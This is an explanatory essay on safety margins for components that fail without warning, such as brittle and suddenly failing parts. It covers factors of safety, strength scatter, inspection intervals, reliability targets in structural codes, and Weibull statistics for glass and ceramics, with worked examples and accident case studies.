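# Safety margins for components that fail without warning

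## Why some components fail without warning, and what a safety margin is

A safety margin is the distance between the conditions that engineers expect a component to meet and the conditions that would break it. Bridges, lifts, gas tanks, aircraft engines and circuit boards all have one. Many parts also change noticeably before they fail. A tyre loses tread, a bearing grows noisy or a steel beam sags, and someone who inspects the part in time can take it out of service. A measurable change that precedes failure by long enough to act on is called a precursor. Other parts break with no usable precursor, so most of their protection has to be in place before they enter service.

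The most common way to state a margin is the factor of safety, which is the ratio of the load a component can bear to the load its designers expect it to bear. *Factors of safety*, by the engineer who blogs as Dr. Drang (2025), gives the example of a one-inch wire rope that breaks at 103,400 lb and carries 20,000 lb. The factor of safety is 103,400 ÷ 20,000, or about 5.2. Stated as a difference, the margin is 83,400 lb. A rope has basically one way to fail, but a beam can bend permanently, buckle sideways, crumple locally or tear at its connections, and each mode of failure has its own factor. The smallest factor matters most, and designers can miss it if they don't calculate the factor for every mode.

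### Two rods

Suppose a steel rod and a glass rod each break, on average, at a pull of 10 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of a tonne. If each carries 5 kN, both have a factor of safety of 2. As the load slowly increases, the steel rod stretches and thins at one point before it breaks. This is ductile failure, in which large visible deformation comes first. The glass rod looks the same at 9 kN as it did at 1 kN, then shatters. This is brittle failure, a sudden loss of strength with little or no deformation beforehand.

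Glass rods also vary more in strength than steel ones, because a glass rod breaks at its worst scratch and scratches vary. We assume that the standard deviation of strength is 0.8 kN for steel and 2 kN for glass. The load also varies around 5 kN, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.6 kN. Failures happen where the distributions of strength and load overlap, when an unusually weak rod carries an unusually heavy load.

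If strength and load both follow bell curves, the chance of failure is easy to calculate. The average gap between strength and load is 5 kN for either rod. The standard deviation of that gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations, which is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0 kN for steel and √(2² + 0.6²) ≈ 2.1 kN for glass. The average gap is therefore 5 standard deviations for the steel rod and about 2.4 for the glass rod (structural codes call this number the reliability index). The chance of failure is about 1 in 3.5 million for steel and 1 in 120 for glass, though the factor of safety is 2 for both. These figures are made up, and real strengths seldom follow a bell curve far into the tail, but it remains true that the factor of safety, as a ratio of averages, does not account for scatter.

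In *Factor of Safety*, C. E. Stromeyer (1914), a British boiler engineer, made the same complaint to an audience of steelmakers. He imagined ten independent influences on a piece of steel, each raising or lowering its breaking point by one ton per square inch (his totals require half a ton). Ten influences give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and in only one do all ten lower the breaking point. He then compared three lots of steel, each tested nine times and averaging 15 tons per square inch. Results ranged from 14 to 16 tons in the most uniform lot, 13 to 17 in the next, and 11 to 19 in the most scattered. He estimated that the one-in-a-thousand weakest piece would break at 12½, 10 and 5 tons respectively. If that piece sets the limit, the three lots need safety factors of 1.2, 1.5 and 3. He thought most engineers of his day would have accepted the average and applied one factor to all three.

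### How a warning goes missing

Because of scatter, some items are weaker than their makers believe. There are four separate reasons why nobody notices in time.

Some components fail without any physical change beforehand. Power transistors, the switches that control large currents in trains and other electric drives, can burn out when a neutron from cosmic radiation strikes the silicon. According to *Reliability of power electronic devices against cosmic radiation-induced failure*, the neutron sets off a recoil that ionises the material, which may cause the device to break down, even in voltage classes as low as 500 volts. Electronic Design's *Reduce Circuit Zapping From Cosmic Radiation* (2007) attributes a small share of seemingly random breakdowns in the field to this mechanism, at sea level as well as at altitude. No wear leads up to the strike, so testing the transistor beforehand can't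 show that it is about to fail. Engineers can, however, influence the odds of failure through the applied voltage. Shoji, Nishida and colleagues (2011), in *Reliability Design for Neutron Induced Single-Event Burnout of IGBT*, found that the failure rate rises with voltage, and rises sharply above a threshold.

Other components do change before they fail, but the change is hidden or too faint for the instruments in use, so whether a part gives warning depends partly on the equipment used to inspect it. On 28 October 2016 a turbine disk burst in the right engine of an American Airlines Boeing 767 as it accelerated for take-off at Chicago, and one fragment went through the wing and landed 2,935 feet away. The NTSB's *Uncontained Engine Failure and Subsequent Fire, American Airlines Flight 383* (2018), the US accident investigators' report, traces the burst to a defect beneath the surface of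 the metal, from which cracks had grown by a small step on each flight. The airline had inspected that region of the disk in January 2011 and found nothing. Its two techniques detect cracks at or near the surface, and these were deeper. FlightGlobal's *Manufacturing defect caused 2016 uncontained CF6 failure* adds that, in the investigators' view, newer inspection methods could likely have found the defect.

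Whether a component gives warning before it fails also depends on its material. Vasseur, Wadsworth and colleagues (2015), in *Heterogeneity*, fused glass beads into cylinders, some nearly solid and some as much as 45 per cent gas by volume. They crushed the cylinders at about 550 °C and recorded the acoustic signals of cracks forming inside. A common forecasting method assumes that the rate of cracking grows as k/(t_c − t)^p, where t is the time, t_c is the moment of failure, and k and p are constants. After the tests, the team estimated t_c by fitting this curve to the first 90 per cent of each record. For samples with less than about 20 per cent gas, the forecast could still miss by more than the whole length of the test. Forecasts for porous samples were much more accurate, because pores give cracks many places to start and stop, so damage builds up gradually. Dense glass has few such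 places, so it stores the energy and releases it all at once.

Signals like these are hard to rely on because the dense samples, which were stronger, gave poorer warning. They also broke before the predicted moment, which is more dangerous than breaking after it.

A sign may also come too late to act on. On 28 June 2015 SpaceX lost a Falcon 9 rocket that was carrying cargo to the International Space Station. SpaceX's *CRS-7 Investigation Update* (2015), a preliminary account, reported 0.893 seconds between the first indication of trouble and the loss of all telemetry. The company believed that a strut certified for 10,000 lb had failed at 2,000 lb inside the upper-stage oxygen tank. Assembly photographs showed no visible flaw. NASA's *SpaceX CRS-7 Accident Investigation Report* (2018) found no worsening trend in the telemetry beforehand. Its reviewers agreed that a broken strut could have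 freed a helium bottle (a composite overwrapped pressure vessel, or COPV, made of a thin liner wound with fibre and resin), which then struck the dome of the tank. They disagreed that a material defect was the most probable cause, and thought bad installation or damage to the part equally credible.

NASA called it a design error to use an industrial-grade steel casting in the strut without adequate screening or load testing, and without following the manufacturer's advice to keep a factor of safety of 4. It is unclear whether that factor would have saved the rocket. Applied to the strut's certified strength of 10,000 lb, it permits a working load of 2,500 lb. By SpaceX's early figures, the strut broke at about a fifth of its certified strength, so even this generous factor could have been too small. However, the advice concerned the casting at the strut's end, whose own rating may have differed.

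Finally, people may see a warning sign and not recognise it. The Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge, in Washington State, collapsed in a moderate wind in November 1940. Its deck had visibly rippled since the bridge opened four months earlier, and drivers called it Galloping Gertie. Engineers were already trying to calm the motion, but they did not understand that wind could drive the deck into a violent twist and tear it apart. More frequent inspection would only have shown them the same ripple. Dr. Drang counts the collapse as a mode of failure that the whole profession missed because it misunderstood the load.

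### From the first sign to the failure

Maintenance engineers use the term "P–F interval" for the warning time that a precursor gives, according to Reliabilityweb, a trade site for the maintenance profession. The interval runs between two points on a graph of a part's condition against its age: P (potential failure), where some technique can first detect the decline, and F (functional failure), where the part can no longer do its job. Because P depends on the technique, a better instrument lengthens the interval without any change to the part.

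Inspections have to be closer together than the P–F interval, or a part can pass one inspection and fail before the next. Reliabilityweb's *RCM on condition task interval determination* adds that the warning sign must be clear, the interval must be reasonably consistent from one item to the next, and the time left after a late discovery must be long enough to be useful.

Suppose a pump bearing starts to vibrate 12 weeks before it seizes, and a replacement takes 3 weeks to order and fit. In the worst case, the vibration begins just after a check. If checks are 4 weeks apart, the next one finds the vibration with 8 weeks left, which is enough time to replace the bearing. If they are 10 weeks apart, only 2 weeks are left, and the bearing seizes before it can be replaced. The longest safe spacing is the P–F interval (here, the time from first vibration to seizure) minus the response time, or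 12 − 3 = 9 weeks.

The next case has a shorter P–F interval but is otherwise the same. The figures in the last column are based on the assumptions that checks never miss a vibration and that vibrations begin at random times between checks.

| P–F interval | Longest safe spacing of checks | Share of failing bearings replaced in time with a check every 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 9 weeks | 100% |
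| 7 weeks | 4 weeks | 100% |
| 5 weeks | 2 weeks | 50% |
| 4 weeks | 1 week | 25% |
| 3 weeks or less | none | 0% |

If the P–F interval is 3 weeks, even a daily check is useless because the replacement cannot arrive in time. An automatic cut-out that stops the pump at once would bring the response time close to zero, but the checks would still have to become more frequent as the P–F interval gets shorter. An interval of one day requires at least 365 checks a year. An interval of one second requires more than 31 million, and the cut-out must act in whatever part of that second remains after the check. If the interval is zero, no frequency of checks is high enough.

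The effect on risk is plain if we write the chance of a failure in service as a product: the chance that a part starts to fail, times the chance that nobody catches it. Go back to the 12-week bearing with checks every 4 weeks, and let each check miss a vibration one time in ten. At least two checks fall early enough to help, so both miss about one time in a hundred. If 1 bearing in 100 starts to fail each year, about 1 in 10,000 seizes in service. (This treats the two misses as independent. An instrument that cannot see a given defect at all, as with the turbine disk in Chicago, will miss it every time.)

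When the P–F interval is zero, nobody can catch the fault in time, so the full 1 in 100 chance of failure remains. Only the people who choose the material, dimensions and permitted load, or who weed out weak items before use with a proof test (a single deliberate overload), can reduce it, by making the fault less likely. For the glass rod, cutting the chance of failure a hundredfold, from 1 in 120 to 1 in 12,000, means raising the average strength from 10 kN to about 12.9 kN. This raises the factor of safety from 2 to about 2.6, or somewhat more if the scatter in strength grows with the rod. Such a small increase is enough only if the bell curve still holds four standard deviations below the average, which a handful of broken rods cannot establish.

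### Where factors of safety came from

Nineteenth-century engineers relied almost entirely on design for safety, since they had little else. Stromeyer recalled that when iron structures were new, nobody could test the material properly and the mathematics was still undeveloped. Engineers adopted the phrase "factor of safety" to reassure the public, but among themselves took it to mean "measure of our ignorance." Part of that ignorance was in the formulas, which Stromeyer illustrated with a beam whose steel reaches its elastic limit at 10 tons per square inch and breaks at 30. The true ratio of breaking stress to elastic limit is 3, but the customary formulas for bending gave 4.5.

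Cast iron is cheap and easy to mould, and it is strong under compression but brittle under tension. Inman's *When cast iron was king* (2009) contrasts it with wood, which bends visibly under too much weight, whereas cast iron could look sound and shatter a moment later. In 1847 a railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester, built of cast-iron sections trussed with wrought iron, gave way under a train. An article in American Scientist classes the failure as a brittle fracture, which leaves the metal near the break almost undistorted. A Royal Commission then examined the use of iron in railway structures. According to *1849-1850 Royal Commission bridge safety factor study*, which rests on notes from a 2015 lecture and deserves some caution, the commission consulted designers who proposed safety factors from 3 to 7, and it settled on 6.

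Later handbooks gave each material its own safety factor. Fidler's *Safe Or Working Stresses For Cast Iron Wrought Iron And Steel*, in a building manual of the period, reports the factors that the engineer Stoney recommended for girders under a steady load: 6 for cast iron and 3 for wrought iron. For cast-iron pillars exposed to sideways shocks, Stoney recommended 10. Opinions differed, and the Board of Trade's factor for cast-iron girders ranged from 3 to 6. In tension, Fidler allowed only 1½ tons per square inch for cast iron and 5 for wrought iron, but in compression he allowed 8 for cast iron and 4 for wrought iron. Pulling the metal opens a crack or bubble and squeezing closes it, so the extra caution applied to tension, where flaws do the most harm.

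*Working Stresses* asks for an allowance of 30 per cent to cover air-holes and other defects in castings, and judges cast iron poorly suited to moving loads. Unlike wrought iron, cast iron cannot yield a little around a hole and pass the load to the surrounding metal, so a hidden bubble determines the strength of the whole girder. Lack of warning is not among the stated reasons, and it probably had less influence than hindsight suggests. For steady loads, the *Machinists' and Draftsmen's Handbook* recommends safety factors of 4 for wrought iron, 5 for steel, 6 for cast iron, 8 for wood and 15 for brickwork. These factors do not strictly follow brittleness, since wood has a higher factor than cast iron even though it creaks and sags before it breaks.

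## How structural codes demand more margin against sudden failure

Nineteenth-century handbooks gave each material a factor of safety, mostly without accounting for the scatter in its strength. Modern structural codes, the rulebooks for buildings and bridges, start from the chance of failure. Code writers choose a target for the reliability index (β), then work back to factors that designers can apply without doing any statistics. The index was 5 for the steel rod and about 2.4 for the glass one. *Reliability-Based Performance Indicators for Structural Members* (Ghosn, Frangopol and colleagues, 2016) compares the targets in codes from North America, Europe, Asia and Australia. They differ widely, partly because code writers treat ductile and brittle failure differently.

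### From β to a factor of safety

Call the strength of a part R and the largest load it will meet Q, and write μ for a mean and σ for a standard deviation. If R and Q are independent and follow bell curves, the calculation for the two rods becomes

β = (μ_R − μ_Q) / √(σ_R² + σ_Q²)

The chance of failure is about 1 in 740 for a β of 3, 1 in 9,300 for 3.7 and 1 in 185,000 for 4.4.

Designers need a ratio. Let θ = μ_R/μ_Q, which is the factor of safety worked out from averages. Let V_R and V_Q be the coefficients of variation of strength and load (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Dividing top and bottom by μ_Q gives

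β = (θ − 1) / √(θ²V_R² + V_Q²)

and squaring both sides and solving the quadratic for θ gives

θ = [1 + √(1 − (1 − β²V_R²)(1 − β²V_Q²))] / (1 − β²V_R²)

Suppose the coefficient of variation is 0.15 for strength (V_R) and 0.20 for load (V_Q). For a reliability index β of 3.7, β²V_R² is 0.308 and β²V_Q² is 0.548, so the required ratio of mean strength to mean load, θ, is 1.829 ÷ 0.692, or about 2.64. For a β of 4.4, θ is 1.934 ÷ 0.564, or about 3.43. Raising mean strength by about 30 per cent therefore cuts the probability of failure roughly twentyfold.

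A quite different mix of scatter can give the same ratio. *Structural Safety Criteria* (Köhler, 2025) gives an example with less scatter in strength (0.10) and much more in load (0.34), where a β of 3.8 again requires a ratio of about 2.6.

The formula breaks down when βV_R reaches 1, because its denominator is then zero. If V_R is 0.25, no factor of safety gives a β of 4. This happens because the bell curve extends below zero and so includes parts with negative strength. Code writers often prefer a lognormal curve for strength, which never falls below zero. ASCE 7, the American standard for loads on buildings, has approximate formulas based on the lognormal curve, which Ghosn and colleagues reproduce. Combined, these formulas give θ ≈ (1 + 0.8βV_Q) × exp(0.7βV_R). In the worked example the two ratios become 2.35 and 2.70, so the same step in β requires 15 per cent more strength instead of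 30. Few full-size members are tested because the tests are expensive, and the results seldom show which curve is right so far from the average.

### The JCSS targets

In *Target Reliability*, the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international committee of structural engineers, suggests values of β for one year of service. Its table gives the yearly chance of failure in brackets.

| Relative cost of making the structure safer | Minor consequences of failure | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
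|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | 4.7 (1 in 1,000,000) |

Failure has minor consequences for structures such as silos and masts, moderate ones for offices and flats, and large ones for hospitals, theatres and main bridges. The middle cell, 4.2, covers the most common design situation. The worked example uses the targets at the two ends of the middle row, 3.7 and 4.4, so a hospital needs about 30 per cent more strength than a silo with the same scatter (or 15 per cent with the lognormal curve).

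JCSS separates brittle failure from ductile failure, and divides ductile failure according to whether the part has reserve strength after it yields. It recommends a higher reliability for an element likely to collapse without warning than for one whose collapse gives people time to act. It does not specify how much higher, so an engineer who starts at a reliability index of 4.2 could follow the recommendation by moving one cell right or down in the table, to 4.4, or by doing both, to 4.7. With the bell-curve formula, the smaller step requires about 8 per cent more strength and the larger about 24 per cent.

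### Codes that state a number

ASCE 7 gives reliability targets that depend on whether a failure is sudden and whether the damage spreads widely through the structure. Ghosn and colleagues reproduce the targets from the 2010 edition, which cover loads other than earthquakes and refer to 50 years of service.

| Kind of failure | Low risk to life | Ordinary buildings | Substantial risk to life or the economy | Essential facilities |
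|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sudden nor widely spreading | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.25 | 3.5 |
| Either sudden or widely spreading | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4.0 |
| Sudden and widely spreading | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.25 | 4.5 |

For an ordinary building, the permitted chance of failure per year is 30 in a million if the failure is gradual and stays local, 5 in a million if it is sudden or the damage spreads, and 0.7 in a million if both are true. A beam that snaps and harms nothing else therefore has the same target as one that sags slowly and brings down its neighbours. With the scatter of the worked example and the bell-curve formula, the three targets require ratios of 2.13, 2.48 and 2.93.

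ASCE's targets look lower than those of JCSS mainly because they cover 50 years rather than one, which gives a structure more chances to fail. On a one-year basis, ASCE's 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 become about 4.0, 4.4 and 4.8. The usual JCSS target of 4.2 then lies between ASCE's targets for gradual and for sudden failure.

Offshore guidelines issued in 1995 by Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian classification society, allow a platform with no alternative path for the load a yearly chance of failure of 1 in 10,000 if significant warning comes first, but only 1 in 100,000 if none does. Both limits are ten times stricter when the consequences are serious. An alternative load path relaxes the limit tenfold, as warning does.

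American bridge specifications, published by AASHTO, the association of state highway officials, require designers to multiply loads by a modifier that combines factors for ductility, redundancy and the importance of the bridge. The ductility factor is at least 1.05 for components that break without yielding, 1.00 for conventional details, and as low as 0.95 for components with extra measures to make them ductile. According to Ghosn and colleagues, a combined modifier of 1.10 raises β from the usual 3.5 to about 4.0 over 75 years, and 0.95 lowers it to 3.0.

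A fixed multiplier adds less reliability where strength varies more. In the worked example, 10 per cent more strength raises a β of 3.5 only to about 3.8. If V_R is 0.20 instead of 0.15, the same 10 per cent raises it to about 3.6. Brittle components most need the added reliability, but their strength tends to vary more, so they gain less from the multiplier.

The American Concrete Institute's code for concrete buildings, ACI 318, requires designers to multiply a member's calculated strength by a factor φ, which is lower for members that fail suddenly. In the 2011 edition, φ is 0.90 for a ductile section, whose steel bars stretch well past their yield point before the concrete crushes, so that the member cracks and sags first. It is 0.65 for a section whose concrete crushes before the steel has stretched much, as in an ordinary column with separate steel ties. To support the same load, a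 tied column needs 0.90 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.38, times the calculated strength of a ductile beam. If a continuous steel spiral surrounds the column's core, φ rises to 0.75, because the spiral holds the crushed concrete together and the column can deform further before it gives way. Shear, which can split a beam suddenly along a diagonal, also has a φ of 0.75.

Canada's bridge code, CSA S6, has the most detailed scheme, which applies to bridges already in use. Allen (1992), in *Canadian highway bridge evaluation*, set out how the 1988 edition arrived at targets between 2.0 and 3.75, from considerations of life safety and from experience. The purpose was to spend a limited budget for strengthening bridges where it would do most good. In a later edition, the target depends on how the element fails, what its failure does to the bridge, and how well anyone can inspect it. These are the targets for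 an element whose failure brings down the whole bridge:

| How the element fails | Nobody can inspect it | Inspection records are available | The evaluator directs the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suddenly, with no strength left | 4.00 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Suddenly, with some strength left | 3.75 | 3.50 | 3.25 |
| Gradually | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.00 |

Every target is 0.25 lower if the bridge would stay up without the element, and 0.50 lower if the damage would remain local. Mufti, Bakht and colleagues (2018), in *A Case for Adding an Inspection Level Related to SHM*, give examples: a column that buckles fails suddenly, and nobody can inspect the webs inside a hollow slab. A higher target raises the load factors in the evaluation, so the bridge may end up with a lower weight limit. (Mufti and colleagues want a further column, with lower targets, for bridges fitted with sensors.)

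In the table, inspection lowers the target less for an element that fails suddenly. Between the first column and the last, the target falls by 0.50 for gradual failure but by only 0.25 for sudden failure with no strength left. For the latter, moving from existing records to an inspection under the evaluator's direction does not lower the target. This is consistent with the P–F interval, since better inspection is of little use when there is hardly any time between the first sign and the break.

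Engineers can also misclassify an element. Mufti and colleagues describe a load test on a type of steel truss bridge that evaluators assume will collapse if one main member buckles. A sloping member failed but kept some of its strength, and the truss stayed up. The usual classification would have given the bridge a target of 3.75 or 4.00, but its actual behaviour would have justified a lower one.

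### The people who could have got out

The usual argument for the extra margin is that it protects human life. Mufti and colleagues report that the goal stated in the commentary to the Canadian code is a consistent risk to life for every component of a bridge. In a lecture on the same code, Bartlett defines risk as probability times consequences, where the consequences depend on the warning and the number of people at risk.

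Suppose n people are on a structure, the yearly chance of failure is P, and a share s of them cannot escape in time. The expected number of deaths is then P × n × s a year. If nobody escapes a sudden collapse (s = 1) and nine in ten people escape a gradual one (s = 0.1), a structure that fails suddenly must have one-tenth the yearly chance of failure to be as safe as one that fails gradually with the same number of people on it.

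The calculation can also start from the targets and give the share of people they imply would escape. Det Norske Veritas's factor of ten implies that nine in ten would escape, and ASCE's factor of six for ordinary buildings implies five in six. In the Canadian table, the ratio between gradual failure and sudden failure with no strength left ranges from about 5 to 15, which implies between four in five and fourteen in fifteen.

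These shares are plausible, but they are not measurements. Ghosn and colleagues note that code writers calibrated the central target in each table to structures that had performed well, but usually based the other targets on their own experience. The codes may therefore agree because engineers on different committees made similar guesses.

The chance to escape cannot be the whole explanation, because few members of the public are ever near a wind turbine, yet designers commonly set the target for a turbine part by whether it is ductile with reserve strength, ductile without it, or brittle. The yearly β ranges from 3.09 to 5.20, which corresponds to a yearly failure probability between 1 in 1,000 and about 1 in 10 million. A warning also protects property, because the owner can stop the turbine and repair it. Ghosn and colleagues offer another reason for high targets, which is that engineers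 have had little long-term experience with turbines.

The case for extra margin against sudden failure also depends on whether cost or risk to life sets the target reliability index, β. Liu, Yang and Frangopol (2021), in *Determining Target Reliability Index of Structures Based on Cost Optimization*, calculate one β that minimises cost and another that keeps the risk of death acceptable, then take the higher of the two. If the cost-based β is higher, a change in how many people could escape does not affect the target unless it is large enough to make the risk-based β the higher one.

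### Scatter is a different reason

Brittle parts also need more margin because their strength varies more (it also tends to fall as the part gets larger). The greater variation raises the ratio needed to reach the target β without changing the target itself. With the lognormal formula and a β of 3.7, increasing V_R from 0.15 to 0.20 raises the ratio from 2.35 to 2.67. Increasing β from 3.7 to 4.4, with V_R still at 0.15, raises the ratio from 2.35 to 2.70. Two engineers could therefore specify almost the same factor of safety for different reasons, one because the material's strength varies widely and the other because people would have no time to leave before a failure.

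The two explanations lead to different margins when circumstances change. If the extra margin is needed because strength varies, a manufacturer who brings V_R back down to 0.15 can reduce it, even for parts in a crowded theatre. If it is needed because people would have no time to escape, it has to stay however uniform the parts become, but a structure that people never enter could do without it. A part that varies widely in strength and also fails suddenly needs both allowances, and its ratio is about 3.15.

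Codes often don't separate the margin for sudden failure from the margin for uncertain strength. The ACI 318 commentary justifies the low strength reduction factor (φ) for columns that crush on the grounds that they are less ductile, are more sensitive to variations in the concrete, and generally support a larger area of the building. Ghosn and colleagues give the target reliability indices behind the factors as 4.0 for tied columns and 3.5 for beams, in both bending and shear. Shear failure is more sudden than bending failure and has a lower φ, but its target is no higher. The lower φ for shear therefore seems to compensate for poorer knowledge of shear strength, not for the lack of warning.

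The JCSS guidance recommends a lower reliability target when the coefficient of variation of strength or load exceeds 40 per cent, because a high target would cost too much. It also recommends a higher target for components that fail suddenly. A brittle part with widely varying strength could therefore qualify for both adjustments, and the guidance gives no rule for combining them.

Cost has the opposite effect on the margin for connections. The American steel code sets a target reliability index of 3.0 for members and 4.5 for the bolts and welds that join them. Ghosn and colleagues explain that connections fail in a brittle way with severe consequences, and that strengthening them adds little to the price of a building. The gap of 1.5 is much larger than the 0.5 that ASCE adds for suddenness, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to the lack of warning.

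### Reductions that designers cannot see

Bažant and Yu (2006), in *Reliability, Brittleness, Covert Understrength Factors, and Fringe Formulas in Concrete Design Codes*, object that φ accounts for only part of the strength reduction in these codes. Code writers often fit a formula for brittle failure, such as shear in a concrete beam, to the lower edge of the test results instead of the middle. Designers then apply the formula with a specified concrete strength that is already below the average. Both steps lower the calculated strength further, but designers see only φ, so they cannot work out the real margin or the chance of failure. Bažant and Yu want codes to give the average formula with its scatter and to make every reduction explicit.

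European data show that the partial factor written in a code can be a poor guide to the full safety margin. A designer who follows the Eurocodes takes a deliberately low "characteristic" strength for the material and divides it by a partial factor. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) lists these factors along with the average strengths, the scatter, and the average difference between the real strength of members and the strength the design formulas predict. Multiplying the components of the margin together gives the full ratio of average strength to design strength.

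| Member | Visible partial factor | Full ratio of average to design strength | Combined coefficient of variation of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced concrete in bending | 1.15 | 1.28 | 0.08 |
| Steel in bending | 1.00 | 1.39 | 0.07 |
| Aluminium in bending | 1.10 | 1.64 | 0.16 |
| Concrete in compression | 1.50 | 1.72 | 0.17 |
| Timber in bending | 1.30 | 1.84 | 0.22 |
| Masonry | 1.50 | 2.29 | 0.24 |

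Steel has a margin on its strength, although it appears to have none. Only about 1 piece in 10,000 is weaker than the characteristic strength, compared with 1 in 20 for concrete, and steel beams carry on average 15 per cent more than the formula predicts. Concrete and masonry have the same visible factor, but the full ratio for masonry is a third higher.

The full ratios broadly follow the scatter, which leaves little room for any extra margin against sudden failure. Concrete in compression, which crushes with little warning, has a full ratio 24 per cent above that of steel in bending and 35 per cent above that of reinforced concrete in bending. Scatter alone would account for about 31 and 27 per cent respectively, by the lognormal formula with a β of 3.8. Köhler and colleagues measure all these members against a single target of 3.8 over 50 years, however they fail.

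They also find that designs following the same rules have β values from 2.4 to 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.46. ASCE raises the target β by 0.5 for sudden failure. If American designs vary about as much, a brittle member with the higher target could easily turn out less reliable than a ductile one with the lower target.

### What a target leaves out

A target β is a way of carrying the good record of existing structures over to new ones, not a forecast of how often structures will collapse. Ghosn and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary structures that have performed well. Their calculated values of β average 3.52, and a code writer who adopts this as the target obtains a load factor of 1.56 and a strength factor of 0.90. Better data then show that the members are weaker and more variable than assumed, and the average β of the same structures drops to 2.33. With 2.33 as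 the new target, the calculation gives almost exactly the same design factors, once both sets are scaled to a strength factor of 0.90. The structures' good record determines the design in both cases. An extra margin for sudden failure has no such support unless someone calibrates it to brittle members with a good record of their own.

The JCSS table also excludes failures due to human error or ignorance, so its targets describe a structure as designed rather than as built. The table would not cover the collapse at Tacoma Narrows, where the engineering profession had misunderstood the effect of wind.

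The calculated chance of failure excludes errors, which limits what a higher reliability target can achieve. Suppose errors bring down 1 structure in 20,000 each year, regardless of margin. Raising the reliability index β from 3.7 to 4.4 cuts the calculated chance of failure by a factor of twenty, but the total chance falls by less than a factor of three, from about 1 in 6,300 to 1 in 18,000.

Extra strength absorbs some mistakes. A part with 30 per cent more strength than it needs can lose 23 per cent of its total strength to bad workmanship and still have its original factor of safety. But none of the increases in these codes would have been enough to save the strut that SpaceX believed had broken at a fifth of its certified strength. JCSS relies on supervision of design and construction to prevent gross errors, and its targets hold only if that supervision works.

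## Choosing design stresses for brittle materials from strength statistics

The strength of glass and ceramics can vary so widely that the bell-curve formula behind structural codes nearly stops working. Engineers therefore use a different curve for these materials, based on how they break.

### The worst flaw

Every piece of glass or ceramic contains small flaws, such as scratches, pores and specks of foreign material, and a load concentrates stress at the tip of each one. Like cast iron, these materials cannot yield to relieve the stress, so once it is high enough at one tip, a crack runs through the whole part. At a stress σ, this happens to any flaw larger than

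a = (1/π) × (K_Ic / Yσ)²

where K_Ic is the material's fracture toughness (its resistance to cracking) and Y depends on the shape of the flaw. A flaw four times as large therefore halves the strength.

*Fracture statistics of ceramics* (Danzer, Supancic and colleagues, 2007) reports the strengths of 30 bars of silicon nitride, a ceramic. The weakest broke at 651 megapascals (MPa, or newtons per square millimetre) and the strongest at 905. By the formula, the flaws that broke them measured about 0.045 mm and 0.023 mm respectively. A flaw about 0.02 mm larger therefore made one bar 28 per cent weaker than another of the same material and shape.

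### From a chain to a formula

A chain fails when its weakest link fails. Suppose each link has a 1 per cent chance of breaking under a certain load, independently of the others. A chain of 100 links then has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, chance of surviving that load, and a 63 per cent chance of breaking. *Size Effects in Brittle Materials* applies the same multiplication to a solid part, treating each small element of its volume as a link.

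Each element has a tiny chance of containing a flaw that is critical at stress σ. Adding these chances over the whole part gives N, the expected number of critical flaws. As the elements become smaller and more numerous, the product of their chances of survival approaches e^(−N), so the probability of failure is F = 1 − e^(−N).

N is proportional to the volume of the part. It also rises with stress, because a higher stress makes smaller flaws critical and small flaws are more common. In 1939 Waloddi Weibull assumed that N rises as a power of the stress, which gives the formula that now carries his name:

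F = 1 − exp[−(V/V₀)(σ/σ₀)^m]

Here V is the volume of the part and V₀ the volume of a test specimen. The characteristic strength σ₀ is the stress at which 63.2 per cent of specimens break, as Guerra Rosa (2014) defines it. The exponent m, called the Weibull modulus, is smaller when strength varies more. The coefficient of variation is roughly 1.2/m, so it is about 12 per cent when m is 10 and about 2.5 per cent when m is 50. The imaginary glass rod that broke at 10 kN on average, with a standard deviation of 2 kN, would have an m of about 5.8.

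Weibull chose a power of the stress largely because it was simple and fitted his data. Later researchers found a physical basis for it. If the number of flaws of size a is proportional to 1/a^r, strength follows Weibull's formula with m = 2(r − 1). The silicon nitride bars had an m of 15, so r was 8.5, and flaws twice as large were about 360 times rarer.

### Size and scatter

A large part is more likely than a small one to contain a bad flaw. For two parts with the same chance of failure, the formula gives

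σ₂/σ₁ = (V₁/V₂)^(1/m)

If m is 10 and the second part has 100 times the volume of the first, the larger part has (1/100)^(0.1), or 63 per cent, of the smaller part's strength, even though the material is the same. If m is 50, it has 91 per cent.

The second calculation concerns the safety factor. Half of all specimens break when (σ/σ₀)^m equals ln 2, or 0.693. For a one-in-a-million chance of failure, (σ/σ₀)^m must be 0.000001. The designer therefore has to divide the median strength by

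(0.693 / 0.000001)^(1/m) = 693,000^(1/m)

which is 3.8 for an m of 10 and 1.3 for an m of 50. Take a ceramic whose specimens have a median strength of 300 MPa and an m of 10. The permitted stress is 78 MPa for a part the size of a specimen, and 49 MPa for a part of 100 times the volume, so the full factor is about 6.1.

This margin accounts only for scatter in strength, since the calculation treats the load as known exactly and includes no allowance for failure without warning.

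### Loads that last

A strength test takes seconds or minutes, but a window may carry a load for weeks. Flaws in glass under tension grow slowly, with the help of moisture, until one of them becomes critical. Engineers call this loss of strength static fatigue. NASA's *Strength Design and Verification Criteria for Glass, Ceramics, and Windows* (2011), which the agency revalidated in January 2026 for crewed spacecraft, sets out how to calculate it. For a long, shallow surface flaw of depth a, the stress intensity at the tip is K = 1.1σ√(πa). The flaw deepens at a speed v = v₀e^(λK), where laboratory tests supply v₀ and λ for each kind of glass. The time to failure is the time that K takes to climb from its initial value K_i to K_Ic:

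t = [2 / (1.21πσ²)] × ∫ (K/v) dK, from K_i to K_Ic

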